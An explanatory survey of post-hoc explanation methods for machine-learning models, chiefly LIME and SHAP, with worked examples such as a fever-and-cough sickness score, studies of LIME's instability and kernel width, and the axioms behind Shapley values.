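# Post-hoc explanation methods and industry explainability toolkits, 2016 to 2021

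## What a post-hoc explanation is

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model made a prediction. A separate procedure produces it after the model is trained, without changing the model. The model takes in individual inputs called features, such as an applicant's income, a word in a document or a pixel in an image, and returns an output such as a probability of default. Many accurate models combine their features through thousands or millions of learned numbers, and nobody can follow the whole calculation, so post-hoc methods give a shorter account of its result. Between 2016 and 2021, a few of these methods spread from research papers into open-source libraries and the cloud services of IBM, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The two best known are LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule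 from game theory.

### Accurate models that nobody can read

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) The project still chose logistic regression.

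The reason was that another system in the project, which learned readable if-then rules, had produced a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used it to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to repair that fault, such as dropping the asthma feature, but they had no way to look for similar faults. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

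In lending, the person asking for an explanation is often an applicant whom the bank has turned down. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, note that an explanation can expose discrimination, uncover a mistake in the applicant's file, or show the applicant what to change. These uses don't all require the same explanation, since the factor that weighed most in a refusal may be one the applicant can't change. Some lenders avoid the difficulty by using simple models. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a motive.

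### Reading the model instead

In a linear model the output is a starting value plus a weighted sum of the features:

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) explain in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the sign of each weight k in a linear model gives the direction of a feature's effect and the weight's size gives its strength, although correlation between features can make this reading unreliable. A generalised additive model replaces each weighted feature with a curve, so that risk can stay low until the age of 50 and climb afterwards. Caruana and colleagues fitted such a model to one of the old pneumonia datasets, with terms for 46 individual features and ten pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on that dataset, so the readable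 model recovered most of the difference. It also learned the asthma pattern, but as a separate term that an expert could see and delete.

Even a model with a simple form can be hard to understand. Lipton points out that a linear model with very many features, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A feature's weight can also change with the other features in the model. For example, vaccination may raise or lower the predicted risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

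The need for post-hoc explanations depends largely on how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that the highest accuracy on large datasets often comes from models that even experts struggle to interpret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predict arrests equally well. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as those that banks and hospitals keep.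 For images, Rudin grants that deep learning brings major gains in accuracy but argues that designers can still build in some interpretability. The case for post-hoc explanation is therefore stronger for a photograph classifier than for a loan model.

### What the explanation describes

Lipton distinguishes two senses of "interpretability". Transparency concerns how a model works. A post-hoc explanation gives the user information from the model beyond its prediction, and it may be useful without revealing how the model works. People explain their own decisions this way, without access to the workings of their brains.

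An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. The distinction hardly matters for a linear model, because the same weights apply to every input, but it matters a great deal for a complex model. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a toy task in which one class of points fills a right-angled triangle in the plane. Both coordinates matter equally overall, but near either of the two short sides the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate, and both count only along the hypotenuse and at the corners. The paper also uses a model trained to distinguish the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. The local explanations showed that one relative differed by its smaller petals and the other by its larger ones, which a global ranking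 with "petal size" at the top would hide.

A method is model-agnostic if it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted explanation methods to have this property so that users could compare different kinds of models and explain kinds not yet invented. Other methods need access to the model's internals, such as a neural network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes.

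Most of the methods that spread after 2016 produce a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. Other kinds of explanation include rules, similar past cases and counterfactuals, which are small changes to the input that would have changed the decision. An attribution measures contributions from a baseline. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give the example of a model that predicts who survived the *Titanic*. The baseline is the 32% chance of survival with no information about a passenger, and the model predicts 67% for one adult woman in third class. Being female raises the prediction, being in third class lowers it, and being an adult lowers it slightly. Together, these contributions account for the change from 32% to 67%.

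The baseline is the reference input, or set of inputs, that produces the starting figure. Users have to choose it, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices: a row of zeros, the population average, random draws from the training data or, for a picture, a blurred copy. Changing the baseline changes the difference that the attribution divides. An applicant's income of 40,000 may count in favour of a loan when compared with an income of zero, and against it when compared with the average applicant's income.

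Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user may not be able to tell which. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this premise and require the explanation to match the model only in the neighbourhood of the input being explained. This is a fair reply, but somebody still has to decide how large the neighbourhood is and check the match inside it. Lipton adds that the neighbourhood can be tiny, because moving a single pixel may produce a very different explanation with some image methods.

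An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model calculates them. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and never receives race. Both features correlate with race in the American data that Rudin has studied, so a second model that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions. Its explanation, "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", would fit the outputs but misdescribe the calculation. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too.

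### The sickness score

Attribution runs into trouble even when the model hides nothing. Lundberg and Lee use a made-up sickness score with two features, fever and cough. A patient with neither symptom scores 0, a patient with fever alone or cough alone scores 5, and a patient with both scores 2. Let F be 1 if the patient has a fever and 0 otherwise, and let C do the same for cough. The score is then

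f = 5F + 5C − 8FC

| Fever (F) | Cough (C) | Score (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

Take a patient with both symptoms. How much did fever contribute to the score of 2?

Without the last term, the score would be 5F + 5C. The patient would score 10, and fever would contribute 5 points with or without a cough. The term −8FC takes effect only when both symptoms are present, and the formula doesn't determine how much of the −8 to attribute to fever. Even someone who can read the whole model therefore can't tell from it alone how much fever contributed. An explanation method has to supply a baseline and a rule for dividing the joint effect, and different methods give different answers for the same patient.

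### Precursors, and a timeline

The main ideas are older than the tools that made them popular. Baehrens and colleagues proposed in 2009 to explain a prediction by the gradient of the class probability at that input. For classifiers that give no probabilities, they fitted a second classifier to imitate the first and took the gradient of the second. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient idea to image networks. One backward pass gives the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel, and a heat map of the sizes of those derivatives is called a saliency map. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, instead passed the output score back layer by layer to the pixels, dividing it among the neurons in each layer and keeping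 the total constant. They noted that more than one way of dividing the score keeps the total constant.

A second line of work hid or replaced features and observed how the output changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed in 2010 why hiding one feature at a time can fail. In the expression "1 OR 1", masking either input leaves the result at 1, so both inputs look irrelevant. They instead used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a total among players by averaging what each adds over all the orders in which they could join. They estimated it by random sampling because the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features. For "1 OR 1", each input gets 1/8. The two shares add up to 1/4, the difference between the actual result of 1 and the 3/4 chance of a 1 when both inputs are unknown. In 2016, Datta and colleagues arrived at a similar calculation, quantitative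 input influence, which replaces inputs with random values to break the correlations between them. In their example, a moving company's hiring model approves 20% of women. Scrambling the gender field doesn't change the number of women approved, but scrambling the field for lifting ability raises it. The model was therefore using lifting ability, even though gender correlated with its decisions.

The main methods and products then followed within six years:

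- 2016: quantitative input influence (May); DeepLIFT, which compares a neural network's activity on an input with its activity on a reference input (May); LIME (presented in August); Grad-CAM, which draws coarse heat maps from a late layer of an image network (October).
- 2017: integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input (March); SHAP (May); counterfactual explanations of automated decisions (November).
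- 2018: Anchors, a method by LIME's authors that explains a prediction with an if-then rule; TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute Shapley values for models built from decision trees; IBM's commercial monitoring service AI OpenScale.
- 2019: the open-source libraries InterpretML from Microsoft, AI Explainability 360 from IBM and Captum from Facebook; Google Cloud's Explainable AI service.
- 2020: Amazon's SageMaker Clarify.
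- 2021: Google's Vertex AI platform, which includes feature attributions; Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard.

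## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) alters one input many times, records how the model's output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model is called a surrogate because it imitates the more complex original, and its weights are the explanation. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025.

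### The algorithm

To explain one prediction, LIME goes through five steps:

1. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text the parts are words. In an image they are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The model itself may work with something less readable, such as lists of numbers that stand for words.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed. Removing a word deletes it, and removing a superpixel paints it grey.
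3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output, such as the probability of one class.
4. It gives each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It selects K parts and fits a weighted linear regression to them. The selection uses Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so sets many of them to zero.

The weight in step 4 comes from an exponential kernel:

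π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the original x and the copy z, for example cosine distance for text and ordinary Euclidean distance for images. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as the search for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model and z′ is a string of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy kept. L adds up the surrogate's squared errors, giving more weight to errors on nearby copies. Ω penalizes complexity. For a linear surrogate, it is zero if the surrogate uses at most K parts and infinite if it uses more. Finding the exact minimum under that penalty takes too long, so LIME uses Lasso to approximate it.

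Removing a number from a table is less straightforward. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that, by default, LIME divides each numerical feature into four ranges that hold equal shares of the training data. For each altered copy, it picks a random range for every feature, then a random value within that range. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each feature is still in its original range. The explanation therefore gives a weight to "age is between 37 and 48" rather than to age itself.

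The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model, not on the size of the dataset. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Inception, Google's image network, took about 10 minutes.

"Why Should I Trust You?" also described two cases in which LIME can't give a faithful answer. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible, so a list of patches can't describe what the model does. And if the model's output is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will match it. The paper suggested measuring the surrogate's errors on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

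### The sickness score again

The sickness score for fever and cough, 5F + 5C − 8FC, has only four possible inputs, so random sampling is unnecessary. The patient again has both symptoms, and removing a part means removing a symptom. The table shows two surrogates for this patient. The first weights all four inputs equally. The second halves an input's weight for each symptom removed, as the exponential kernel does at a width of about 1.2.

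| Fever | Cough | Model | Surrogate, equal weights | Local weight | Surrogate, local weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.22 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.22 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 3.56 |

With equal weights, the surrogate is 2 + F + C, so each symptom has a coefficient of +1 and fever appears to make the patient sicker. Local weights change each coefficient to −1/3, so fever appears to make the patient healthier.

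Both answers are averages of the same two effects. Adding fever to a patient with a cough changes the score from 5 to 2, an effect of −3. Adding fever to a patient without a cough changes it from 0 to 5, an effect of +5. Equal weights give (−3 + 5)/2 = 1. Local weights count the first effect twice as much as the second, because the patient has a cough, and give (2 × (−3) + 5)/3 = −1/3. If each removed symptom multiplies the weight by q, the average effect of fever is (5q − 3)/(1 + q). This is negative when q is below 0.6 and positive when q is above 0.6, and nothing in the model makes a q of 0.5 more correct than a q of 0.7.

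Neither surrogate gives the right score for the patient it is meant to explain. The first predicts 4 and the second about 2.9, because a sum of separate terms cannot represent the joint effect −8FC.

### Choosing which predictions to show

One explanation reveals little about a model as a whole, and people can read only a limited number. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed submodular pick, which chooses a small set of explanations for a person to read. It first explains every input in a dataset and puts the sizes of the weights in a grid, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. A feature's overall importance is the square root of its column's total. The procedure then builds the set one input at a time, each time adding the input whose explanation contributes the most total importance from features not yet covered. Finding the best possible set is computationally hard,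 but this greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and limited each model to 10 words per review. These models are readable, so the researchers knew which words each one used. LIME's lists of 10 words contained over 90% of them. This is good evidence for models of that kind, but the test didn't check whether the sizes of the weights were right. Nobody can run the same test on a neural network whose true features are unknown.

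The other main experiments involved people. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, learned to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers and appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism class. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many such words, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

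Crowd workers with no training in machine learning compared explanations from the two classifiers and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each condition had 100 workers, who each saw six posts with up to six words highlighted per post. They were good at picking the better classifier, and did best with LIME explanations chosen by submodular pick. They also did well with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one, so part of the benefit came from seeing a reasonable list of words, whichever method produced it.

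In a third experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words for it to ignore. Ten people each produced a new classifier, five more people worked on each of those, and a final round brought the total to 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers never saw those pages. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average.

The best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier. The researchers trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. The predictions included a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky".

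| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the same students answered twice about the same ten pictures, and no comparison group looked again without explanations. Snow is also an easy case for LIME, because it fills whole patches of a picture. The study does support the claim that LIME can help trained people notice this kind of flaw.

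### Different runs, different explanations

LIME removes parts of the input at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this noise because altered copies far from the original get little weight. Later tests found that the noise can be small or severe, depending mainly on the number of features and the number of altered copies.

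Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one prediction by a random forest trained on breast cancer data with 30 features. Each run used 1,000 copies and returned five features, but only three features appeared in every run. They also tested a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 points in time (600 features in total). They measured agreement between two lists as the number of features in both divided by the number in either. For the top five features, the average agreement between runs was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another, so a doctor who ran LIME twice on either patient would typically see two mostly different lists.

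LIME's explanations vary less between runs when there are few features and many copies. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, using 12 features and 5,000 copies. The rankings from repeated runs had a median correlation of 0.944, and the top three features typically stayed the same. Kernel SHAP, which fits a similar regression with different weights, reached 0.997. For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1, from ten runs on each of 100 pictures, with each picture divided into the same patches every time.

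Even modest variation between LIME runs can hide a real effect. Patel also grouped people's ages into bins in six different ways before passing them to the same model. In four of the six cases, the weight LIME gave to age changed no more than it did between two runs on unaltered data.

Zhou and colleagues' fix, S-LIME (Stabilized-LIME), chooses the number of copies automatically. Lasso adds features one at a time, and at each step S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate would probably still beat the runner-up in a fresh sample. If not, it calculates how many copies would make the ranking reliable and starts again with that many, up to a limit. With as many as 100,000 copies, agreement on the top five features for the two sepsis patients rose to 1.0 and 0.78, but the extra copies require more queries to the model.

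Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, removed the randomness from LIME. Their method sorts the training data into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the input and fits the linear model to the real cases in it. Ten runs gave identical explanations, whereas LIME's feature lists for a neural network differed by 39% to 58% on average, depending on the dataset. Consistent explanations can still be wrong, however. All three of their medical datasets split into only two clusters, so the "neighbourhood" of an input was one of two large groups. The method also needs access to the training data, which an outside user may not have.

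Theory also helps explain why narrow neighbourhoods need so many copies. *GLIME* (2023) considers the case in which LIME keeps or removes each part with equal probability. With 20 parts, only about one copy in 50,000 then has at most one part missing. A narrow kernel gives almost no weight to the others, so the regression depends on a handful of copies. The paper proves that LIME's answer is stable if there are enough copies. The number it shows to be sufficient grows in proportion to d⁵ · 2⁴ᵈ · exp(4/σ²) for d parts, though far fewer may be enough in practice. GLIME instead draws its copies from close to the input. BayLIME, another variant, makes the regression weights more stable by using prior assumptions about them. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) argues that such methods reduce the instability but don't eliminate it, because they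 still depend on fixed sampling rules.

### How wide the neighbourhood should be

Using more copies can't fix the problem with the sickness score, where LIME's answer changed sign with the kernel width even though there was no sampling. Garreau and von Luxburg found a similar effect in a simple linear model, f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that the model ignores. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gave weights of about 11.4 to x₁, −4.1 to x₂ and roughly zero to the others. The features and signs were right, but the sizes were misleading because x₁ and x₂ matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the weight of x₂ vanished. They proved that, for linear models, each LIME weight is the true slope multiplied by a factor that differs between features and can be zero.

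Their analysis measured distance slightly differently from LIME's default. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) finds that in a setting closer to the default, the kernel width can't cancel LIME's weights for a linear model, but the number of ranges can. In one example, dividing each feature into five ranges instead of four pushed every weight close to zero. This can happen when an input lies in the middle one of five equal ranges, because a linear model's average output there is the same as its average over the other four, so being in the middle range appears to make no difference.

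Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, found that LIME breaks down when the kernel is too narrow, even though almost any smooth function looks straight from close enough. (Their S-LIME, for Smoothed LIME, is unrelated to the method of Zhou and colleagues.) On a wine dataset, a width of 0.1 made all the feature weights zero, because nearly all the kernel's weight fell on the original input and the regression had nothing to compare it with. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. S-LIME lets parts of the input fade gradually and keeps all copies within a distance set by the width, so the feature weights approach the model's gradient as the width shrinks. It can't be used for text, where a word is either present or absent. It also returns zeros for random forests at small widths, because a forest's output is flat almost everywhere and changes in jumps.

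The default kernel width in LIME's software is three quarters of the square root of the number of features. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) argues that this is too wide to count as local. Its proposed variant, HF-LIME, reduced the surrogate's error by 64.8% on average across several datasets, models and widths. A smaller error makes the surrogate more faithful at a given width, but *Green LIME* (2025) says a reasonable width is difficult or even impossible to specify when the shape of the model's output is unknown, as it usually is for people who need LIME. Text may be easier, since *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports that widening the kernel hardly changed the explanations of linear models.

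A LIME explanation can be stable and still fit the model poorly. In Patel's study, the top three features hardly ever changed, yet the typical surrogate accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the model's output over the weighted copies. Users who check LIME only by rerunning it would miss the poor fit.

### How to divide an image

For images, the user must also choose the patches. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested this choice on a neural network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. They compared two standard superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with a plain grid of 16 rectangles and with boxes that character-recognition software drew around blocks of text. They measured how well repeated runs agreed on the ranking of the patches. They also started from a blank page, restored the patches in order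 of importance, and scored how quickly the network's confidence recovered.

| Patches | Agreement between runs | Recovery of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.764 |

The grid was the most stable, partly because a regression with 16 unknowns needs fewer copies than one with an unknown for each of many small fragments. But the text boxes showed more accurately what the network used.

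The choice of regions can also decide whether LIME exposes a flaw. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier research found that networks rely on these codes for 25% to 50% of predictions. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents, and with text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the background around it, so someone reading only the top-ranked regions would have had no reason to suspect the network.

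## Shapley values and the SHAP framework

LIME's explanation of the sickness score depended on the kernel width. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) replaces the choice of kernel width with the Shapley value, a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Lundberg and Lee argued in 2017 that this is the only rule that meets three reasonable conditions, and that several existing explanation methods already had the same form as SHAP.

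### Averaging over orders of joining

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Shapley value with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If employees arrive one at a time, the change in profit from each arrival depends on who is already there. An employee's Shapley value is the average change in profit from their arrival over all possible orders, with every order weighted equally.

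For a model, the features take the place of the employees. A value function v gives the model's output when only some of the features are available. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S.

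In the sickness-score example, take the symptom-free patient as the baseline, so that a symptom outside the set counts as absent. The value function is then 0 for no symptoms, 5 for either symptom alone and 2 for both. There are only two orders:

| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | +5 | −3 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | +5 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

The rule splits the joint effect of −8 equally between the two symptoms, so each gets 5 − 4 = 1. The two attributions add up to the patient's score of 2.

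Aaron Fisher's *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* gives an invented example in which an analyst estimates the chance that a health worker has COVID-19 from three facts: no dry cough, a fever and a positive nasal swab. The estimate is 10% with no facts and 98% with all three. Fever adds 10 percentage points if the analyst learns of it first, but only 3 if the analyst already knows just the swab result, which by itself raises the estimate to 96%. Averaged over the six possible orders of learning the facts, the absence of a cough contributes about −3 points, the fever +7 and the swab +84, which add up to the 88-point rise.

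The usual case for this rule rests on four axioms, which Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, summarise as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two players who always contribute the same amount get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who never changes the total gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its shares.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four.

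### Six methods in one class

Štrumbelj and Kononenko had applied Shapley values to predictions in 2010, so that step wasn't new. Lundberg and Lee's contribution was to connect them with methods that had no obvious link to game theory. They first presented the connection in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) and developed it in the 2017 paper. Their starting point is that an explanation is itself a simple model:

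g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φₙz′ₙ

Each z′ is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the starting value, and the other φs are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee call any method with explanations of this form an additive feature attribution method. They found six, which differ in what they put in place of an absent feature:

| Method | What stands in for an absent feature |
|---|---|
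| LIME | A deleted word or a painted-over patch |
| DeepLIFT | A reference value that the user chooses |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Zero, in effect |
| Shapley regression values | A new model trained without the feature |
| Shapley sampling values | Values from the training data |
| Quantitative input influence | Random values that break correlations |

They then set out three properties that an additive explanation should have. Local accuracy requires the starting value and the attributions to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires an absent feature to have an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if adding a feature raises one model's output by at least as much as another's, whichever other features are present, the feature's attribution must not be lower for the first model.

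According to Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 1, only Shapley values have all three properties. They concluded that any additive method not based on Shapley values must lack local accuracy, consistency or both. LIME's equal-weights surrogate for the sickness score, for example, lacks local accuracy because it predicts 4 instead of 2.

### A missing condition

The theorem needs a fourth condition, symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee had called redundant. Fisher showed that their three properties hold for any weighting of the orders, including one that puts all the weight on a single order. If fever always joins first in the sickness score, for example, fever gets +5 and cough gets −3, even though the two symptoms play identical roles in the formula. These attributions still add up to 2 and satisfy consistency.

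Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, found a similar counterexample and proved a corrected theorem that includes symmetry. By then, the incorrect version had spread. For example, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) derives uniqueness from efficiency, monotonicity and missingness, and mentions symmetry only as an additional property.

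Most people would accept symmetry for the sickness score, so the repair has little drawback there. The drawback is greater when features arrive in a natural order. Fisher describes a doctor who examines a painful arm and then orders an X-ray. The examination can change the diagnosis greatly, but it would add little after the X-ray. SHAP gives both orders equal weight, although doctors almost always examine the arm first, so it can understate what the examination contributes in practice. In the COVID-19 example, using only the orders in which the swab comes last raises the fever's share from 7 points to 10.

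In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) also consider the standard axioms too restrictive for many explanations. They drop the symmetry axiom so that users can favour certain feature orders, such as those that put causes before their effects. The attributions then depend on what the user believes about the causes.

### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee also showed how to get Shapley values from a regression like LIME's. Their version, Kernel SHAP, drops LIME's penalty for complexity and weights each combination of present and absent features by

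π(z′) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

Here k is the number of features present in the combination, and C(n, k) is the number of combinations of that size. Kernel SHAP gives high weights to combinations with very few or nearly all of the features, because these show most directly what a feature adds when it joins early or late. With 15 features, a combination of one or 14 features gets about 1,700 times the weight of a combination of seven. LIME instead gives more weight to copies close to the original input.

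The weight is infinite when no features or all features are present. In practice, this forces the linear model to match the baseline output and the actual prediction exactly. For the sickness score, the starting value must therefore be 0 and the two attributions must add up to 2. The two remaining combinations, fever alone and cough alone, have equal weights of 1/2. The regression therefore minimises

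½(5 − φ_F)² + ½(5 − φ_C)², where φ_F + φ_C = 2

The minimum is at φ_F = φ_C = 1, the same answer as the average over orders.

| Fever | Cough | Model | LIME, equal weights (2 + F + C) | Kernel SHAP (F + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Both regressions give each symptom +1, but with three or more features their coefficients generally differ too. The table also shows that an explanation can satisfy local accuracy and still be a poor guide to what the model would predict if one symptom disappeared. Kernel SHAP is exactly right for the patient and the baseline but misses by 4 points for a patient with one symptom, whereas LIME misses by 2 points everywhere.

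Game theorists already knew that Shapley values solve a minimisation problem of this kind. Lundberg and Lee reported a proof for models with up to 10 features and checks on thousands of larger random models. Van Batenburg judged the published proof incomplete and gave a complete one.

### The cost of an exact answer

The Shapley formula uses the value of every set of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of sets. The sickness score has 4 sets, a model with 20 features has about a million, and a model with 30 has about a billion. Each value can also require many runs of the model, because SHAP defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, so a program has to fill in the missing features repeatedly and average the results.

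Sampling avoids evaluating every set of features. One approach draws a random order of the features, starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time in that order, and records each change in the output. Each feature's average change over many orders approaches its Shapley value. Kernel SHAP instead draws random combinations of features and estimates all the attributions in one regression, so each run of the model contributes to every estimate. Both methods can give different attributions when repeated on the same prediction, as LIME can.

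Some models allow a shortcut. If the model is linear and its features are independent, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average:

φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

If a credit score rises by 0.5 for every thousand dollars of income, an applicant who earns 10,000 dollars more than average gets a Shapley value of +5 for income. Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, compared 24 algorithms for estimating Shapley values. Those designed for one type of model were much faster than those that work for any model, whose estimates were also subject to random variation.

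### The 2017 experiments and the reviews

Lundberg and Lee first tested how many runs of the model each method needs. They used two decision trees, one that relied on all 10 of its features and one that relied on only 3 of 100. For one input to each tree, they estimated a single feature's attribution 200 times at each number of runs. Kernel SHAP came closer to the true Shapley value with fewer runs than sampling random orders did. LIME's estimates could differ substantially from the Shapley value, as expected, because it uses different weights. The test fairly demonstrates Kernel SHAP's efficiency, but on only two attributions.

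The next experiments compared the methods with human judgement. Crowd workers read about a simple model and divided its output among the inputs. In one study, 30 people divided a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. In the other, 52 people read about three men who together earned money based on their group's best quiz score. The first man answered 5 questions correctly, the second 4 and the third none, so they earned 5 dollars. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. The first man adds 5 dollars if he joins before the second man and 1 dollar if he joins after, for an average of 3.

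Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. Their figures show the most common answer in each group, not how many people gave it. The task was also to share credit, which favoured a rule designed for that purpose. The study therefore supports the view that Shapley values match common ideas of a fair division in two small cases, but it didn't test whether these values help anyone predict a model's behaviour or correct the model.

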